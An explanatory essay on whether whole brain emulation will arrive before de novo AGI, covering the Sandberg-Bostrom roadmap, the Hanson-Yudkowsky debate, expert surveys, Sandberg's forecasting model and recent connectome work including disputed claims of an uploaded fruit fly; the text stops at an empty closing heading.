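# Will whole brain emulation arrive before de novo artificial general intelligence?

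## What are the two routes to human-level machine intelligence, and what counts as coming first?

Engineers might reach human-level machine intelligence by two routes. One is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. The other is to design or train an artificial intelligence that copies no particular brain. Today's large AI models belong to this second route, which would lead to de novo artificial general intelligence, or de novo AGI ("de novo" means "from scratch"). Since the 2000s, writers on the risks of AI have disagreed about which will arrive first and whether the order affects humanity's safety.

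Nearly everyone who now compares the dates expects de novo AGI to come first. People still disagree about whether that order is bad.

Forecasters on the public site Metaculus give emulation a 1.3% chance of coming first, based on 434 participants in the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016). A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, reports little overlap between the plausible dates for the two technologies and says that everyone who has thought about it seems to agree. Even scientists who take human emulation seriously as a goal consider it "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026). But "first" can mean several things here, and how people would build each kind of machine helps explain why.

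### How each would be made

The standard account of emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Emulation means scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation more strictly than simulation. They write the state of a system at time t as x(t). A rule f turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g turns the state into outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of the states, so that the behaviour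 matches because the inner workings match. A copy of a brain probably can't meet this strict standard, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system soon diverges from any copy of it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done, even if it isn't exactly what the original would have done.

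Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that, in this usage, a large language model is a simulation of human behaviour and not an emulation of a brain. Its makers start with random parameters and adjust them on vast amounts of text until the model predicts the next words well. They never scan a brain. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth lists only computing hardware and AI research as requirements for de novo AGI, and considers enough of both to be sufficient. He pictured programmers devising the algorithms themselves. Training now does much of that work, but the two requirements still apply.

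Neuromorphic AI falls between the two routes because it borrows working principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that researchers already know the brain is a neural network that learns by reinforcement and handles perception in layers. A few more principles of that kind, he suggested, might let programmers build a working intelligence while ignoring most of the biology. According to Eth, neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less knowledge of its details. The research behind neuromorphic AI and emulation overlaps, which is one reason to doubt that emulation could ever arrive first.

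### The three inputs to emulation

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model of working neurons, and run that model on a large enough computer.

Scanning means recording which neurons connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions between them) and how strongly. The 2008 roadmap focuses on destructive methods, in which technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's participants agreed that a scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

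Even a perfect scan provides only a wiring diagram. To run an emulation, modellers also need to know how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Much of the route's appeal is that they don't need to know how the whole brain produces thought. Robin Hanson, an economist who calls an emulated human mind an "em", made the same distinction in an interview, Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

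Neuroscientists have not yet established how much detail the rules must include. The 2007 workshop used a scale of eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum mechanics, and most participants settled on levels four to six. Level four tracks the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. Level five adds the voltages and ion channels inside each cell, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals. Choosing any of these levels assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level the fine detail stops mattering to the behaviour above it. They accept that emulation is infeasible if this assumption is false.

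The rules must also cover plasticity, the way a brain rewires itself as it learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts the problem by timescale. A neuron's immediate response takes milliseconds, and biophysicists have understood the equations for decades. Lasting changes in the strength of synapses take minutes to hours, and the growth and pruning of connections takes days to weeks. Scientists know less about the slower processes, partly because the microscopes that can resolve a synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can observe the same synapse at that resolution before and after learning.

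Computing power was the third input in 2008, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) does not give it a separate heading. The report divides the field into recording activity in living brains, mapping connections, and computational neuroscience, which combines the two into a running model. The change reflects the current difficulty, which is a lack of data rather than computing power. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300, and biologists published its connectome, the full map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986. There is still no convincing digital worm because nobody has the data to set the neurons' parameters correctly.

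### Why it matters which input arrives last

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the three capabilities were unlikely to all mature at the same time. Whichever matures last will largely determine how much warning the world gets.

If computing power is the bottleneck, laboratories would be able to scan and model any brain but could afford to run only small ones. As chips got cheaper, they would emulate insects, then mice, then larger mammals. The public would have years to get used to the idea before the first human emulation, which would need an enormous computer.

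Now suppose that computers are already plentiful and the missing piece is a sharp enough scan or a good enough model of the neuron. Once somebody supplies it, the same method can be extended quickly from simple animals to complex ones, in fairly small projects on fairly small computers, so society might have little time to prepare. A finished emulation is a file, and the costly scan need happen only once per person, so its owners could run as many copies as they had machines for. The world might go from no emulations to a large population of them in a short time.

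The roadmap gives a reason to expect this more abrupt version. The mass market for games and other software funds faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Much of the work of extracting cell types, synapses and parameters from images has no such market and few people working on it, a pattern that the digital worm fits.

The surprise would be smaller because a scan would be hard to hide and there is little spare hardware today. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish scanners with too little resolution from scanners that are merely slow, and if speed is the obstacle, progress depends on funding. Present estimates suggest that scanning would be very slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the imaging of one human brain at roughly 16,000 microscope-years, even with faster optics than anyone now uses for the job, and at about $4 billion. The same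 post estimates that one human emulation would need some 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, against a world stock of about 40 million at the end of 2026. All of those chips together could therefore run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. But if the scan and the model take another two decades and chips keep getting cheaper, there could be enough hardware to run far more.

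Forecasters can infer little about when emulation will arrive from a trend in just one of the technologies it requires. Alstott (2014) argues that any accurate forecast of emulation must account for the likely bottleneck, and shows that forecasters may be able to identify it even when their estimates for the separate technologies are noisy.

### What "first" can mean

In September 2026, soon after scientists released a new connectome of the male fruit fly, videos spread online of a "fly brain" playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Among the demonstrations whose code he could find, most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber player had learned one track and could not manage others. Using a real connectome in a program is evidently not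 enough to count as emulating a brain, and people use different criteria for what does count.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several levels of success for an emulation. A "functional" emulation produces the basic activity of a brain, such as sleeping and waking states. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but isn't a copy of any particular person. An "individual" emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. An emulation at a still higher level can fill a social role, such as by doing all the tasks of an ordinary job. They also list consciousness and the survival of personal identity, but set both aside as too poorly understood to test.

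The first human emulation may not be a copy of a particular person, which is how uploading is popularly pictured. Schons expects the first ones to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. In The Conversation, Bostrom thought the technology would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve a person's beliefs and personality.

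An emulation might also be unable to learn. Most existing models implement the fast responses of neurons but leave out plasticity. A human emulation built this way could take in a question and perhaps answer it, but could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That would be a major scientific achievement, but the emulation would be of no use as a colleague. It would fail the roadmap's species-generic standard, which requires a full capacity to learn, and presumably the Metaculus question's criteria as well, which require an emulated human that is "functioning, lasting, sane".

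At $2 per chip-hour, running an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, while a senior knowledge worker costs about $200. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour of its thinking would still cost $8,000. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gave a similar median, $7,620 per subjective hour for the first success, though their range ran from $138 to $381,000 and only 41 people had answered. At these prices, an emulation would serve only as a demonstration. Hanson's scenario, in which ems take over almost all paid work, begins only when hiring one costs less than hiring a person, so the cost would have to fall 200-fold from $40,000 an hour. Affordable emulations might follow the demonstration by decades if computing power is the last input to arrive, or almost immediately if the neuron model is.

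Definitions of human-level AI also vary. Bostrom's article in The Conversation uses a survey's definition, under which a machine must be able to do the work of most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person. Metaculus requires a digital entity that matches or surpasses humans in "most or all core human cognitive capabilities", which presumably excludes physical work. A weaker standard would be to outperform people at many cognitive tasks. Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models had already done this, so by that standard AI has come first.

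On the stricter readings, which route came first can depend on how emulation is defined. For example, progress in AI might stall while a laboratory pools scans and recordings from hundreds of donors to produce a generic human mind that learns and stays sane. Another laboratory might then finish a de novo AGI a year later. Emulation would have come first by the roadmap's species-generic standard, but not by the definition in Eth, who reserves the term for a copy of a particular human's brain and places a generic one somewhere between emulation and neuromorphic AI. Schons expects to see the generic kind first, so anyone who gives a probability that emulation will come first should say which kind they mean.

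### Why the order seemed to matter

People became interested in which route would come first because they worried about what the first human-level machine would value. A faithful copy of a person would have compassion and other human values, at least so far as that person had them. But the builders of a de novo AGI would have to put such values in, and Eth asks how anyone would explicitly specify fairness or happiness to a machine. He concluded that the world should prefer to have emulations first and let them help with the more dangerous step of building de novo AGI. In May 2024, 60 experts met in Berkeley to explore whether emulation and related technologies could help align AGI with human values, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*. Others think that pursuing emulation would add to the danger; one forum post is titled *A case that whole brain emulation research is net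 harmful*. Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped to make AI safer, but writes that he is now less certain, given how fast AI has advanced.

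## Why expect emulation first, and why expect AI first?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a debate about the future of AI between Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. In November 2008, Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, and took Yudkowsky to think that programmers would more likely write an AI directly. Hanson's reasons were that trends suggested emulation would take two to six decades, while most veteran AI researchers thought success in their own field was many decades away. He called this disagreement modest. Most of the book is about a much larger disagreement over the chance that a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson put at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put at over 10%.

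Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" explores a scenario in which emulation comes first, but doesn't forecast that order. He imagines dozens of groups racing to build the first emulation, a winner perhaps a year ahead of its rivals, and then an economy that emulations dominate. When readers objected, he replied in the comments that the scenario assumed emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", and that other posts would have to explore how likely that was.

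The two met again in June 2011 for a debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson won the audience vote 33 to 32, but the motion was about how much of the world the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control, not about which technology would arrive first. Hanson did say that emulation was the most likely way for the contents of human heads to end up in silicon. Yudkowsky gave no odds, but he thought the brain was so badly designed that nobody should want to build anything that worked like it.

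Hanson expects emulation first because he thinks that people can copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, and that AI research without copying the brain is very slow.

### Can people copy a brain without understanding it?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues for the first premise from what brains evolved to do. A brain's main function is to turn incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of state. Evolution made this process robust, so the physical variables that carry the signals should be fairly well isolated from the cell's other chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could pick out the signals and ignore the rest. A brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so anyone who can model each cell and knows how the cells connect can model the whole brain. Hanson allows up to a millennium for science to understand individual cells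 that well, so this part of the argument doesn't establish a date.

A plan by David Dalrymple, a mathematician and AI safety researcher known as davidad, depends on the same premise. The plan is to scan a brain in great detail and then train a machine-learning system to turn the scan into equations that predict the brain's activity. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a dialogue about the plan between him, Anders Sandberg and others.

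The dialogue includes an argument that such a scan could leave out most of the biology. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than across a synapse. Everything else in fast thought must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across membranes. The scan would have to record the membranes and synapses, and the density of the various proteins in them that shape each cell's response. One participant gave about a 70% chance that these proteins would block the plan, since nobody yet knows how to label enough kinds of them at once.

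The same dialogue includes a rough estimate of the cost of imaging a brain. Technicians would swell the tissue to 11 times its size in each dimension, so a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. If a cell's shape turned out to reveal its protein densities, much faster X-ray imaging would be enough, and the equipment might cost $3 billion.

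Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, replied the next day with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He also wants a human connectome, and thinks collecting it is the slow and expensive part. But he expects modellers will then have to work out what the brain's circuits are for before any emulation runs properly.

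One of his examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses during breastfeeding. Their behaviour is easy to describe in a sentence, but reproducing it from the properties of the cells took researchers about 20 years, even though these neurons are unusually easy to reach and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do. The answer involved chemicals released from the cells' dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs. In another example, an animal learns to avoid a food that was followed by nausea hours later, apparently because a novel taste starts molecular processes that last three and eight hours. A laboratory that characterised the neurons involved over a few seconds would get data that made no sense.

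Byrnes doesn't think the cell-by-cell method saves as much work as it seems to. Its appeal depends on the brain having few types of component but a great many types of circuit built from them. He suspects that there are about as many types of component as types of circuit, because the components are so varied. He also suspects that the number of circuit types is in the low thousands at most, since about 20,000 genes have to specify the entire body.

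An experiment could do much to settle this. Researchers can grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, thin enough to film while the cells fire. They could record one, then slice and scan it, and test whether a model built from the scan alone reproduces the recording. If it did, using rules learned from other tissue and without anyone working out what the circuits do, davidad's premise would look sound. If models kept failing until somebody understood the circuit, Byrnes would be right. The recording would have to run for many hours, because a match over a few seconds wouldn't test the slow processes Byrnes describes. An organoid also has no behaviour to check, so a worm would be a better subject. The dialogue suggests testing whether an uploaded worm remembers where it had learned to look for food.

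The failure so far to build a convincing digital worm is only weak evidence for Byrnes's view, because the modellers lack data as well as understanding. Byrnes notes that davidad has worked on the worm and remains hopeful. If Byrnes is right, emulation could still come first, but the knowledge that made it possible would also let people build brain-like AI. He expects the gap between the two to last a couple of years at most.

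### Is AI centuries away?

Hanson's second premise comes from his view of what makes a mind powerful. At Jane Street he compared a mind to New York, which outperforms any better-planned city in the desert because it already has thousands of things in it. On this view, AI researchers must accumulate a mind's contents through many small insights, while an emulation gets them all at once. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine whose design somebody could work out. He pointed to how little of the genome can be devoted to the brain, and guessed that about ten more large insights would be enough.

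To measure how fast the small insights were arriving, Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked people who had spent 20 years in AI how far their subfield had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he put progress in his own area, probability, at 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He kept asking people he met until 2017. AI Impacts lists all the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page its staff updated as new ones came in. If a subfield covers a fraction p of the distance in 20 years at a constant pace, the full distance takes 20/p years, of which 20/p − 20 remain. The last column below applies this formula to some of the answers.

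| Subfield | Respondent and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | already past human level | 0 |
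| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

Hanson first concluded that AI had "at least a century to go", and perhaps many centuries. In a talk on *The Age of Em* he estimated two to four centuries, which is what 5–10% implies. At that pace, a century of work would cover only 25–50% of the distance to human level, so in the book he expects other AI to be less than halfway there when ems arrive.

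The result depends heavily on whom one asks. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) repeats the calculation and gets a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's respondents. Machine-learning researchers answered a similar question in a 2016 survey, and their answers imply a median of 36 years. Hanson suggested that the difference might arise because he asked only veterans. That explains part of it, since the answers of the eight people in the 2016 survey with at least 20 years in their subfield imply 142 years, while those of the 69 with less than ten years imply 24. Newcomers may exaggerate, but they would also report a faster pace if most of the progress was recent. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving describes Hanson's respondents as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress".

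The assumption of a constant pace was also doubtful at the time. Four of the nine respondents who told Hanson whether progress was speeding up said it was, as did 67% of those in the 2016 survey. Human-level AI also doesn't have to wait for the typical subfield. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of skills. Language turned out to be the subfield that mattered most. Extrapolating from Cardie's 20% gives human-level language processing in 2093, yet by 2025, as Schons noted, language models were already outperforming people at many cognitive tasks.

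These models also weaken the argument that emulation will come first because contents matter, since they learned a vast amount of what people know from text alone. Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that an AI could take such content from the internet, though he thought it would need the right design first. After GPT-3 appeared, Hanson still thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first.

He also judged the two differently, asking how much of the distance people had covered in AI but relying on projected trends for emulation. If he had asked people who model nervous systems how far they had come, he might have got equally discouraging answers, judging by progress on the digital worm.

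### Cheaper emulations and the whole bird

Yudkowsky's most specific objection is to Hanson's account of how emulations become cheap. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expects the first emulation to be too expensive to employ. Its builders then cut corners, checking each time that the emulation stays sane, and easily find savings of several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky asked how they could do that without understanding the software well enough to write their own AI. Someone might emulate a whole bird without knowing how it works, he wrote, but it is a much stronger claim that they could also make the emulation vastly more efficient. If he is right, people who can make emulations cheap can already build AI without emulating a brain.

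Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, and that he meant savings relative to that emulation. This seems a fair but partial answer. Engineers can remove a class of ion channels, see whether the emulation still behaves normally, and put them back if it doesn't, without a theory of thought. Cheaper chips require no understanding of the brain and could provide some or all of the 200-fold fall in cost that emulations would need to compete with human workers. Yudkowsky's objection applies to savings beyond these, and it concerns when emulations become affordable, not when the first one runs.

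People often argue more broadly, by analogy with flight, that AI builders will pick up a few principles of thought without copying neurons. Inventors built aeroplanes long ago, and even now nobody has built a working copy of a bird cell by cell. They needed only a few principles of lift and control, and the Wright brothers got one of these, twisting the wings to steer, partly from watching birds.

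But flight is a single function with a compact theory, and the Wrights could test wing shapes one at a time in a wind tunnel. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether intelligence is like that, so the analogy can't settle their dispute. An aeroplane also doesn't do most of what a bird does, such as perch on a branch, feed itself or heal. Meeting the Metaculus definition of human-level AI is more like building a whole bird than like achieving flight. The analogy does show that a copy needn't come first, but it gives little reason to think that a copy can't come first.

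### What a half-finished emulation would give AI builders

Nick Bostrom accepts much of Hanson's first premise but still leans towards AI. In The Conversation, he wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". He compared it with a mathematical approach from first principles, neuromorphic AI, and brute-force methods such as simulated evolution, and said nobody knew which would arrive first.

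Simulated evolution looked the least practical. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* hosted by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed with what about $500 billion could buy. That sum would buy too little by a factor of between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰.

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that emulation would probably succeed eventually, because it needs mainly incremental advances. He ruled it out for roughly the next 15 years, however, because several of the technologies it depends on did not yet exist. He could not rule out AI over the same period, since somebody might have the right idea at any time. Even if emulation progressed quickly, he thought it fairly likely that AI would arrive first, because partial emulations would lead to neuromorphic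 AI.

Long before anyone can run a whole human brain, emulation researchers will have good models of pieces of brains. Those models will reveal some of the methods by which brains learn and perceive. AI builders need only the methods, so they can ignore any pieces that nobody has scanned. They also don't have to reproduce anyone's memories or keep a simulated person sane. Each advance towards emulation therefore also helps AI builders, who have less left to do.

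The argument's weak step is the assumption that good models of brain tissue bring understanding. Grace compared emulation to stealing a locked-away technology, where progress at picking the lock reveals nothing about what is inside until the door opens. Christiano thought progress would be more continuous, with each thing people learned from the brain speeding up AI, so he considered emulation somewhat unlikely. But he could also imagine imaging and computing power advancing quickly while neuroscience stayed poor, in which case a working emulation could arrive suddenly.

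The strength of Bostrom's argument depends on the dispute between Byrnes and davidad. If Byrnes is right that emulation requires reverse engineering, the argument is very strong, because people would have to understand the brain before they could emulate it. If davidad's method works, people could build an emulation without learning much they could use elsewhere. In practice, AI developers borrowed neural networks and reinforcement learning from what people already knew about brains, and the large models of the 2020s did not depend on anyone finishing a connectome. The neuromorphic argument would matter more if progress with current AI methods stalled.

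### What AI researchers picked in 2012 and 2013

Experts seem sharply divided over emulation in a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors picked it, while 46% of those from two conferences on artificial general intelligence did. It was the only option on which the groups differed significantly.

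Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches "might contribute the most" to human-level machine intelligence, defined by the ability to do most human jobs. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options. They didn't have to say which approach would succeed first or give a date for any of them. Someone who accepted Bostrom's argument that emulation research would spill over into neuromorphic AI could tick emulation and still expect AI to arrive first. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

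The two percentages also come from small and quite different groups. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied. If 10% of such researchers favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would still include nobody who did about one time in 20. The other group was 72 of the 111 people who had attended the conferences in Oxford. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap four years earlier, so the attendees were probably more familiar with emulation than most AI researchers, and perhaps more sympathetic to it.

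Across all four groups in the survey, 29% ticked emulation, the same share that ticked evolutionary algorithms. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large-scale datasets (36%) together produced today's large models.

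## Where do the estimates stand now, and what moved them?

Soon after Müller and Bostrom's survey, Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) used the roadmap's requirements for emulation to forecast when it would arrive. The median date for the first human emulation was 2064, assuming emulation is possible. The survey's median respondent had given even odds of human-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI was therefore expected about two decades sooner, but both forecasts were so uncertain that either technology could plausibly have come first. Estimates for emulation have changed little since then, and the gap has widened mainly because AI has improved so quickly.

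### How Sandberg arrived at 2064

In the model, the date of the first emulation is the latest of the dates on which a project can meet the roadmap's three requirements:

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing the inputs at random. For computing, he drew a level of detail, centred on the electrophysiological level that the 2007 workshop favoured, and estimated how much computing power it would take. He then drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a possible path for computing prices, based on past prices. The computing date is when the budget first buys enough computing power. For scanning, he assumed that serious research would begin within the following 30 years and then take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience work starts at the same time, but he gave it a standard deviation of 30 years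 because it is the hardest part to predict.

Half of the resulting dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% fall before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become good enough. The results also depend on how one extrapolates the price of computing:

| Assumption about computing | Median date | Middle half of dates | Scenarios where computers never suffice |
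|---|---|---|---|
| Main data set, progress levels off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Older data set, progress levels off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none |

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to Sandberg's assumption that the cost of computing levels off, approaching an absolute floor by about 2040. The last row of the table removes the floor. Computers then always become good enough eventually, but the median date is half a century later, because a steady exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Removing the floor therefore makes emulation more likely to arrive at some point, but not more likely to arrive before AI.

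Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of his scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The guess about neuroscience matters more now than it did in 2014, because researchers now consider data a bigger obstacle than computing speed. The date therefore depends largely on the part of the model with the least evidence. Eth, Foust and Whale anticipated the data problem in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which examines whether emulation is plausible by 2063. One of their two greatest uncertainties was whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data from neurons in a living brain.

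### How far AI has come

At the pace Hanson's typical respondents described in 2012, AI would have covered only another 4–7% of the distance to human level since then. Language models have progressed much faster. They already outperform people at many cognitive tasks, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that a leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. This is not enough to meet Metaculus's definition of AGI.

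Even Yudkowsky, who had expected AI to come first, was surprised by deep learning. In 2011 he guessed that AI still needed about ten large insights, and in 2021 he remarked that deep learning had generalised sooner than he had argued it would. The consensus that AGI will come first now rests on fairly short forecasts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, for example, predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

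### How far emulation has come

Emulation researchers have made the most progress on mapping the brain's wiring. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The male connectome behind the Beat Saber videos has over 166,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (2026). The male connectome also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now trace signals from the brain towards the muscles.

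Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost about $1 billion. Mammalian connectomes are still far from complete. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human cortex, but had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when the 2025 report came out.

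Recording living brains is harder. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, the report's threshold for a whole brain. The best recordings of *C. elegans* capture about half its neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it crawls freely, because it bends and swings its head so fast that tracking software loses the cells. Schons points out that this difficulty partly explains why attempts to build a digital worm have failed. Larger animals are easier to record in some respects.

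In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, around 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full recording of a human brain would need to capture 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, or about 860,000 times as much data. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, closing the gap would take about another 50 years, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to hinder progress much sooner. Recording requires a living brain, so technicians can't slice it and image it over a long period as they can with a dead one.

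Human emulation will therefore probably require a way to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, as davidad's plan does. Nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably. Researchers can best learn how by recording the neurons of a small animal and then mapping the same animal's wiring. One group has recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and scanned the same brain, and expected to finish its connectome in 2026.

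The strongest evidence that wiring alone can be informative is a model of the fly brain that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Mineault explains that they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and took the strength of each connection from the connectome, multiplied by a single number found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that matched real flies reasonably well. But they silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model couldn't learn.

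At the other extreme, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, in 2024. The simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of real speed, partly because the chips spent much of the time waiting for data from one another. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, but MRI can't show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real neuron has. The simulation showed that a computer can handle a network of roughly human size, but it provided almost no evidence about whether anyone can copy a human brain.

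### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less.

Eon's engineers connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as touching sugar activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The software then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses them to set the fly's speed and direction or to start grooming or feeding. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies determine how the legs move. The engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand.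 They describe the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does, and acknowledge that learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's model included none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script could replace the entire brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

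In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme version of this idea by connecting a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than the worm has in total. Realistic movement therefore doesn't show that a brain model is realistic.

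Brunton and colleagues' experiment wasn't a copy of Eon's system. They wrote in *The digital sphinx* that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but a peer reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tried one. A worm's wriggling is also rhythmic, so its circuits might have helped produce the rhythm of walking. The reviewer still considered the challenge to Eon's claims well justified. The same test would be informative for Eon, because if its fly behaved equally well with scrambled wiring, the connectome would be contributing nothing.

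People who want emulation to succeed also objected. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed criteria for success. Eon's demonstration was useful engineering, but it mostly joined parts that existed by early 2025, so it gives little reason to revise the estimated date of a human emulation.

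### From a fly to a human by the late 2040s?

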